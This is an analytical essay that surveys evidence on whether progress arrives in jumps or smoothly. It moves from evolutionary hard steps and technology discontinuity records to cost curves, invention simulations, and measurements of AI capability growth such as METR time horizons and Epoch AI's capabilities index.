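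The dates from Kay and colleagues partly support this. The partnership that produced mitochondria began around the time oxygen first built up, but much of the host cell's development came earlier. Oxygen explains the timing of animals less well, because by some estimates it reached a sufficient level hundreds of millions of years before animals appear in the fossil record. Photosynthesis produced the oxygen, so one improbable step in its evolution could have delayed all the later steps that depended on oxygen.

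Hanson replied to an earlier version of the paper on the blog Overcoming Bias, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, by distinguishing four kinds of step:

- An **enabling** step waits for outside conditions to change.
- A **delay** step takes a roughly fixed time.
- A **try-try** step is a repeated search with a constant chance of success.
- A **try-once** step has a single chance, and the outcome is permanent.

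Carter's hard steps are try-try steps with very long expected waits, while Mills and colleagues rely on enabling and delay steps. Many easy try-try steps in sequence also behave like a delay. For example, 100 successive steps that average 10 million years each will take about a billion years in total, give or take 100 million.

Hanson grants that the environment might have delayed any single step, but he thinks Mills and colleagues don't explain why the gaps between steps are about as long as the time life has left. He also argues that if there were no hard steps, some very unlikely try-once step must explain why we see no other civilisations. The first argument is somewhat weakened because the candidate steps are more evenly spaced than hard steps usually would be. The second depends on how thoroughly people have looked, and Mills and colleagues consider the searches so far very limited.

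The kind of step affects how much warning there could be. Someone measuring oxygen over hundreds of millions of years could have seen a window opening. A try-try step gives no sign before it succeeds, because its chance of success is the same every year. But Overcoming Bias does not extend the hard steps into the future. If humanity spreads far enough to be visible from other galaxies, Hanson expects it to do so in much less than a million years, which would leave no time for another hard step.

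### Bursts when species split

Steps may also occur on a much smaller scale. In 1972, the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most species change little for most of their existence, and that most change happens in short bursts when one species splits from another. These bursts are short on a geological timescale. A burst that takes up 1% of a species' four million years lasts 40,000 years, and a trait could double in size in that time while growing by less than 0.002% a year.

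Fossils support the claim that steady change in one direction is rare. Gene Hunt (2007) analysed more than 250 fossil sequences and found such change in only about 5%. The rest were split about equally between staying much the same and wandering at random. This only partly supports Eldredge and Gould, because random wandering fits neither slow, steady improvement nor long stability.

Genes allow a more direct test. If change depends only on time, living species should all be about equally different from their common ancestor. If splitting itself causes change, lineages that have split more often should have changed more. Mark Pagel, Chris Venditti and Andrew Meade (2006) found this pattern in many groups and attributed about 22% of changes in DNA to bursts at splits. Their method detects more changes along branches where researchers have sampled more species, so they excluded groups affected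 by this statistical artefact.

In *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, Jordan Douglas and colleagues (2025) estimated gradual and sudden change together, using a model in which each branch of a family tree changes at a steady rate and may also start with a burst. They found bursts in an ancient family of enzymes, in the bodies of squid, octopuses and their relatives, and in Indo-European languages. In the squid group, nearly all the change came in bursts.

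This is good evidence that single lineages often change unevenly, but weak evidence about life as a whole. Thousands of lineages split at different times, so their bursts could add up to a smooth total, just as staggered growth in different regions could add up to smooth growth in world population. The origin of the complex cell was also a different kind of event from the appearance of a new squid species.

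### Lists of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted biological and technological milestones on a single chart, from the first life to the personal computer. One axis showed how long ago each event happened, and the other showed the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present.

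The physicist Alexander Panov found a similar pattern in 2005 in a list of events from the origin of life to the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Each gap between events was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many events would occur before roughly 2004. Andrey Korotayev later fitted hyperbolas to two such lists. The curve went to infinity in 2027 for Panov's list and in 2029 for one that Kurzweil had taken from the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis read the same acceleration as the first half of an S-shaped curve and expected change to slow down.

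Modis also tried to measure the amount of change at each milestone. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all milestones were equally important. The calculated change therefore depends only on the time between milestones. Adding a milestone halfway between two others doubles the calculated change at the earlier one, even though the history is the same.

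Choosing more events near the present can produce the whole pattern. If something equally important had happened every year for four billion years, a historian couldn't list every event. They might choose one from 4 billion years ago, one from 2 billion, one from 1 billion, and so on, halving the distance each time. Thirty halvings would bring the list to within four years of the present. Because each gap is half as long as the one before, the rate of important events would appear to approach infinity, a singularity, at the date the historian was writing, whether that was today or the year 1200.

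Actual lists of milestones show signs of dividing recent history more finely than the distant past. Kurzweil's list has separate entries for the computer and the personal computer, which are a few decades apart, but only one for the origin of life. That entry covers three of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions and, if Moody and colleagues are right, the evolution of about 2,600 proteins. If the list divided the origin of life as finely as the twentieth century, it would include many milestones from more than four billion years ago.

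To address the criticism that he chose milestones selectively, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This guards against one person's preferences, but people of the same era share an interest in recent events and know far more about them than about earlier ones. A fairer test would set a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates. The rules for hard steps are imperfect, but they produce gaps of similar length rather than shrinking ones. Population and output figures show that recent acceleration is real, but lists of milestones cannot measure it.

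### Evidence from a single planet

Even a perfect record of the Earth's history would have a bias that no economic series has. Whether life begins on every suitable planet or on one in a trillion, anyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it began. So the success of each step towards humans on Earth is no evidence that the step was likely. The timing of each step is only weak evidence, because observers can exist only where every step finished before the planet became uninhabitable.

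Evolutionary steps that happened more than once are better evidence of how probable such steps are, because humans could have existed without the repetitions. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, and at least four groups besides animals developed bodies of comparable complexity. Innovations like these cannot be very improbable given the right ancestors and conditions. We have no such evidence for the origin of life or of complex cells, because only one example of each is known.

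Mills and colleagues propose testing how hard the steps toward complex life were by looking for gases produced by life in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If many Earth-like planets show signs of life but few have oxygen-rich air, the origin of life was probably easy, and photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was hard. If oxygen is common on the older planets, neither photosynthesis nor the build-up of oxygen was hard.

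## Technology records and experiments on how inventions accumulate

Technology provides many separate cases to study, whereas life on Earth is a single case. Researchers can use historical figures on these technologies to count how often progress jumps and look at what happened around each jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas this way, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

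### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts treated past progress as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress and called those of at least 100 years' worth large. They called a jump robust if they judged it a clear break from an established trend, because a surprising data point is weak evidence of a jump when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

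They found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, since one event can move several measures.

| Event | Measure | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
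| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 |
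| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Averaged over the trends, such jumps supplied about 14% of all progress. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. Both shares are therefore probably higher than they would be for technology in general, and the 32% is at most a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Four of the ten events also come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

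The 32% covers whole histories, some of them thousands of years long, so the yearly rate is more useful for forecasting. That rate was about 0.1% per trend, or roughly a 2% chance of a large, robust jump in any twenty years. But most jumps of all kinds came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better, so an average that includes ancient centuries may be too low for modern technology.

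Measuring jumps in years also makes them much easier to achieve in slow fields. A ten-year jump takes a sudden gain of about 10% if a quantity grows by 1% a year, but a thousandfold gain if it doubles every year. This matters for the two AI trends in the study, neither of which had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, a 2012 program that made important progress in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and AI Impacts had just two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out.

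Whether progress appears to jump also depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. Royal Navy warships grew roughly hyperbolically until the 1860s. Their tonnage jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times, but never that far ahead of a hyperbola. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was 400 years ahead of the usual trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The hyperbola rose to infinite size soon afterwards, but on many measures some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

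### Thresholds

Aircraft could get steadily faster for years without affecting the Atlantic speed record, because they could not cross the ocean. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have held that speed across the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made one in 1919, sixteen years of improvements in aircraft speed showed up in the record all at once, and they crossed about four times as fast as the record liner.

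Missiles had to make a larger jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to go far. Grace estimates that crossing even the narrowest part of the Atlantic requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in the series had managed 288. The Atlantic record alone gave no warning of this jump, but anyone tracking rockets could have seen their speed rising and predicted what would happen when their range reached the width of the ocean.

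Nuclear weapons combined a threshold with a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, which is two doublings. An early nuclear bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. That is eleven more doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the earlier pace. AI Impacts calculates about 7,000 years.

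Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump. A nuclear chain reaction releases far more energy than a chemical one, but it needs a critical mass of material to keep going, so a bomb cannot start small and improve gradually. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, and the United States then spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. A single case is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered most.

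Other records can jump without a technical threshold, because someone starts to want the result. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired 25 miles into the air, while a balloon had reached about 4.5 miles in 1803. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Engineers could perhaps have built one earlier, but they had no reason to until the army wanted to frighten Parisians.

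### Jumps and faster growth

A jump may also be the first sign of faster progress. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

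But the method can count a faster rate of progress as a jump. If progress speeds up from 2 units a year to 12 and the next record comes five years later, that record is 60 units higher. That would have taken 30 years at the old rate, so it counts as a 25-year jump, even though progress was steady over those five years. AI Impacts usually started a new trend only after two surprising points in a row, so some of the 14 coincidences may be one acceleration counted twice. Grace warns that the pattern needs checking.

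Faster progress also doesn't always last. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Within about a century, Egyptians had built a pyramid of 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. By contrast, printing raised the growth rate of book production for centuries, without a clear jump in the level of output. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years after it.

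### From record devices to whole economies

Most of the jumps were in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three metrics closest to overall economic value had none, but they were also the hardest to measure, so AI Impacts may have missed some.

Individual cases suggest why features are more erratic. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. From 1956 to 2018, when cables carried a lot of traffic, their total capacity grew smoothly. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds, may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but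 US cotton production had been rising just as fast before it. Penicillin did not suddenly speed up the decline in deaths from syphilis.

A jump in the best device is weak evidence that output will jump, and even useful devices like the steam engine take time to spread. But a device can matter for reasons other than output. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare, even though they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause explosions.

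### Cost curves

Data on prices avoid some of these problems, because a price describes something that people can actually buy. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected between 10 and 39 years of cost data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory, solar panels and beer. They pretended to stand at a date in the past, fitted several formulas to the data up to then, and compared each forecast with what happened. Two of the formulas did well:

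- **Moore's law**, in a general form, holds that cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- **Wright's law**, named after an engineer who studied aircraft costs in 1936, holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

Wright's law forecast costs slightly better than Moore's law. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If total production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then cost falls at a constant rate of 20% every five years, as Moore's law predicts. A third formula, which combined the two, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Hanson's better-fitting curve for world output also forecast badly.

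The difference between the laws would matter if production suddenly surged. If total production began to double every year, Wright's law would imply a 20% fall in cost every year, while Moore's law would imply no change in the rate at which cost falls. Under Wright's law, cost can therefore fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of production and still drop abruptly in calendar time. The data contained too few surges to test this difference between the laws. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly ahead.

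Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far such forecasts can be trusted. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. In their model, cost falls at a steady average rate, but each year also brings a random shock that permanently shifts the path. They estimated each trend from just five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error is proportional to:

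√(h + h² ÷ m)

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from shocks adding up, and the second from misjudging the trend. With m at 5, a ten-year forecast has five times the error of a one-year forecast.

Actual errors grew with the horizon in about this way, though they were larger than independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years tended to cluster. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond mainly tested. This is good evidence that most trends held, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if trends had broken often. Farmer and Lafond accept that breaks occur, but conclude that they are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

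Their selection of technologies favours continuity, much as AI Impacts' favours jumps. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it had improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This excluded nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A price series also begins only once a product is on sale, so it misses when something first becomes possible. The two studies are therefore compatible. Jumps tend to occur when a new kind of machine is first used for an old task, while costs tend to fall steadily once people are making the machine in quantity.

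Even established cost trends can change pace. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that since about 2010 it has fallen faster for each doubling of the total mass launched. Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond both note that computing has improved superexponentially over long periods. A constant rate may approximate a trend well for a few decades even if the rate changes over a century.

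### S-curves under a smooth total

A common objection is that smooth trends may hide many S-curves. A technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all as it approaches its limits. If a successor takes over each time, the total can keep rising steadily. In telecommunications, for example, the amount of information people could send, multiplied by the distance, grew from 1840 to 2015 without ever jumping ahead by ten years' worth of progress at once, although the technology went from telegraph wires to optical fibre.

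Averaging can have the same effect within one product. Suppose a machine has 100 equally expensive parts, and each part's cost halves overnight about once every ten years. In a typical year about ten parts get cheaper, and the whole machine costs about 5% less. The buyer sees a fairly smooth decline, even though the maker of any one part sees progress only in steps.

The total can still be extrapolated, provided new S-curves keep arriving at about the usual rate. If one invention made all 100 parts cheaper in the same year, the improvements would not average out and the total would jump. Broad technologies that improve many others are therefore more likely than narrow ones to produce a step in an economy. Grace points out that the overall record also bends sharply when a faster-improving technology overtakes the leading one, much as in Hanson's growth modes.

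### Tweaks and leaps

Historical records rarely show the failed attempts between one success and the next, but records of programming contests do. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studies 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Each contest lasted a week, and the average number of participants was about 120. The problems were too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so there was nearly always room to improve. For most or all of the week, everyone could see, copy and modify everyone else's code and see their scores.

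On average, the final best solution was 40 times better than the first. Only about 6% of the 47,967 entries took the lead, and periods without progress alternated with large jumps. Miu and colleagues compared each entry with the leading one, line by line, and called it a tweak if it was very similar and a leap if it was very different. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to 1 among those that took the lead. A leap was five to eight times less likely than a tweak to take the lead.

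Successful leaps improved the score by an average of 0.0033 on a common scale, compared with 0.0003 for successful tweaks. For every leap that took the lead, 16 tweaks did so too, and together they gained about 0.0048, so leaps supplied roughly 40% of the improvement. This figure isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 14%, because a leap here means unfamiliar code, however small the gain. Successful leaps drew on slightly more recent entries than successful tweaks did, which suggests that people making leaps were putting old code to new uses. In a later study of the same contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found that progress came mainly from participants who switched flexibly between copying and innovating.

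The contests were unusually favourable to copying because everyone pursued one fixed goal and could see at once from the scores which solution was best. Entries became more alike as the week went on. In an economy, an invention can also create a new goal, as the aeroplane created a demand for airports, and its value may take decades to become clear. The contests are good evidence that steady refinement and sudden leaps occur together, but the proportions are probably different in an economy.

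In still simpler laboratory studies, small groups build paper aeroplanes, towers of spaghetti and modelling clay, or virtual fishing nets, or learn to tie knots, and researchers observe how the results change as people learn from one another. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022) note in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* that such groups can outperform their most skilled member on short tasks. This supports the idea that skills build up through copying. But a paper aeroplane soon reaches its limits and seldom leads to another invention, so the tasks leave out how one invention opens the way to others.

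### Simulated inventors

Computer simulations can include that process and run it for thousands of generations. In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) simulated a population whose members invent tools in three ways. Very occasionally, someone makes a lucky leap, such as inventing the fishing net. Each leap makes between 1 and 20 related tools useful, such as weights to sink the net, which people invent much more readily. People can also combine a tool from a leap with existing tools, and some of these combinations are useful.

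The result is a long wait for each leap, followed by a burst of related inventions. The table uses the formulas to work through one case, in which a lucky leap occurs every five time steps on average and one in five possible combinations is useful. The case assumes that people find related tools immediately, combine leaps only with other leaps, and forget nothing.

| | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
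|---|---|---|
| Lucky leaps | 20 | 200 |
| Related tools | 210 | 2,100 |
| Combinations | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | 270 | 6,300 |
| Tools added by the next leap | about 16 | about 52 |
| Increase in the total | 6% | 0.8% |

Later bursts are larger in absolute terms but much smaller relative to what already exists. Progress therefore looks like a series of jumps over the first 100 steps but a nearly smooth curve over all 1,000, although the rule never changes. If combinations can be used in new combinations, growth becomes exponential. When people find related tools almost as slowly as they make leaps, the bursts blur together.

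In the full model, people also forget tools, and when they lose a leap, they lose everything that depended on it. The number of tools usually levels off where losses balance inventions. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) adds rare inventions that raise this level, for example by feeding more people, as farming did, or by preserving knowledge, as writing did. In the version without combinations, the level is proportional to the square of the population, so an invention that supports 50% more people eventually allows 2.25 times as many tools. With these inventions added, the model produces rare, large shifts with smaller bursts in between. This pattern looks like Hanson's sequence of growth modes, except that the number of tools stops growing between shifts.

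*Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations and finds that more contact between them can also set off large bursts. All these simulations show that bursts in a record, such as that of stone tools, can occur without a change in climate or the brain, but they can't rule out that such changes happened. The simulations produce either jumps or smooth growth depending on their settings, and nobody has measured how often ancient people made lucky leaps.

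Imitation may also make progress move in steps. In the model of Vidiella and colleagues, people choose among many options by both merit and popularity. The effect of popularity is proportional to an option's share of users raised to a power J. When J is 1 or less, better options spread gradually. When J is above 1, people disproportionately favour popular options, and small improvements die out. Progress then stalls until an invention is good enough to outweigh the popularity of existing options. If J is too high, progress stops altogether. The variety of options in use rises just before each jump, which might give some warning.

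The model also illustrates why results from small groups may not apply to an economy. Suppose that J is 1.5 and only one person has a new invention. In a group of ten, the invention must be about three times as attractive as the established option, apart from popularity, before it tends to spread. Among 1,000 people it must be about 32 times as attractive, and among a million, 1,000 times. A larger population also produces more inventions, so whether it progresses faster depends on how strongly its members follow the crowd.

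## Measurements of AI progress so far

The two AI trends that AI Impacts studied, chess and image labelling, each tracked a single skill. Today's language models attempt many kinds of work, so researchers need a common scale for different tasks. One approach rates each task by how long it takes a person, and another combines many test scores into an index. The data from both approaches cover only a few years, but they are detailed enough for researchers to check for jumps in level and changes in growth rate.

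### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known record comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.
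2. A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

The constant b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 6.75-hour task.

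Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a long horizon does not mean that the model works for that long. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

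In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the twenty months. This is a little slower than the fitted trend, but both endpoints are rough and come from different sets of tasks.

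### A break, an acceleration or a new test

Estimates of the doubling time have become shorter with each update.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, enlarged set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

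The first three figures come from METR (2026), which added longer tasks that January. The new tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%, though the period measured was the same. The later fall from 131 to 110 days is smaller, at 16%, and METR had changed its tasks again by then. The latest figure alone is therefore weak evidence that progress is still speeding up. Even the difference between the first two rows could be noise, because the 95% interval for the second runs from 129 to 211 days.

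Long horizons are also hard to measure. In March 2026, METR was using about 230 tasks from only about 80 families of similar tasks, and the best models could already do most of them (METR, 2026). METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress.

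Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with such errors included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length could make the trend itself wrong, but this has not been tested. Such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to better professionals. This risk matters more for the new tasks because, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of their human times are estimates.

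In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit AI models' time horizons since 2019 much better than a hyperbolic one. This rules out a strong, continuous acceleration over those six years, but not a change in growth rate near the end.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The research organisation Epoch AI looks for such a change in its Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, so it can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

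Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a similar but smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, whose growth rate increased by 40% in October 2024. The estimate of the slower early rate in the scores, and therefore of how much progress sped up, depends partly on scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain.

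A point on the index has no natural size, so "twice as fast" means little without another measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. By that rule, 8 points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months. These doubling times are close to METR's older and newer figures. The agreement is reassuring, although both measures rely heavily on programming and other work with checkable answers.

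Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to the early part of four records and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of the four, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, which suggests that AI had both a jump in level and a change in growth rate.

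However, other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch already knew that reasoning models had been important when it chose to split the data there. The timing also doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break in the index. Epoch's fourth record showed no acceleration. It used unusual programming problems that allow five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained their models for. The change may therefore be specific to skills that companies can train with automatic marking.

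The size of the jump is also hard to measure, because some of the gain comes from better training and some from the extra computing power that reasoning models use for each answer. Epoch AI notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when it uses extended reasoning.

Since September 2024 the index has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, whereas a hyperbola would have kept getting steeper. Large leaps by single models have also become rarer. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, while the leader has changed 17 times since early 2024, about once every seven weeks and with smaller gains.

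### Evidence from inside the companies

A second change in pace may have begun in late 2025, as AI companies used their own models to do more research. Anthropic gave four METR researchers access to internal data for eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, which would mean that AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

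Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to staff polls in which some employees thought AI made them up to twelve times faster.

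The same few data points fit more than one kind of change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step at Claude Mythos, a large model from early 2026, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks adding the unreleased models rules that out. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that economists have traced much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

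OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Despite this elevenfold increase, progress on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points.

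### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An overall index can rise smoothly even when particular abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters scored much higher.

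Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. An exact-match rule gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

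A job with several steps is like an exact-match test, because one failure spoils the result. Suppose the steps are equally hard and independent, and the model can't correct its mistakes.

| Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

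Raising reliability on each step from 90% to 99% cuts failures tenfold and makes a twenty-step job about seven times as likely to succeed. It also makes the time horizon about ten times as long, which takes a year at METR's latest pace. In that year the job would go from usually failing to usually succeeding, even though errors fell at a constant rate. The jump appears because the job counts as a success only if every step is correct. It still matters, since a customer may have no use for a job with 19 of its 20 steps done correctly.

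Later work found that scoring is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. A forecaster may therefore predict a model's average ability quite well and still be wrong about when it will learn a specific skill.

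### Where efficiency gains came from

Progress in training methods also looks smoother in total than when it is broken down by innovation. An earlier estimate was that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published studies still brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

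Most of the missing gain came from one innovation, the transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its advantage over the older design grows with computing power. Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one in a small model, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. After five such increases, it is 32 times as efficient. If companies increase computing power steadily, the gains from a single invention will look like years of steady improvement.

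Gundlach and colleagues therefore trace most of the gain to a very small number of large innovations, whose effects arrived gradually. They note that this makes important inventions hard to recognise early, because a test on a small model may show almost no benefit. A company with little computing power would also have seen far less progress than one with a lot.

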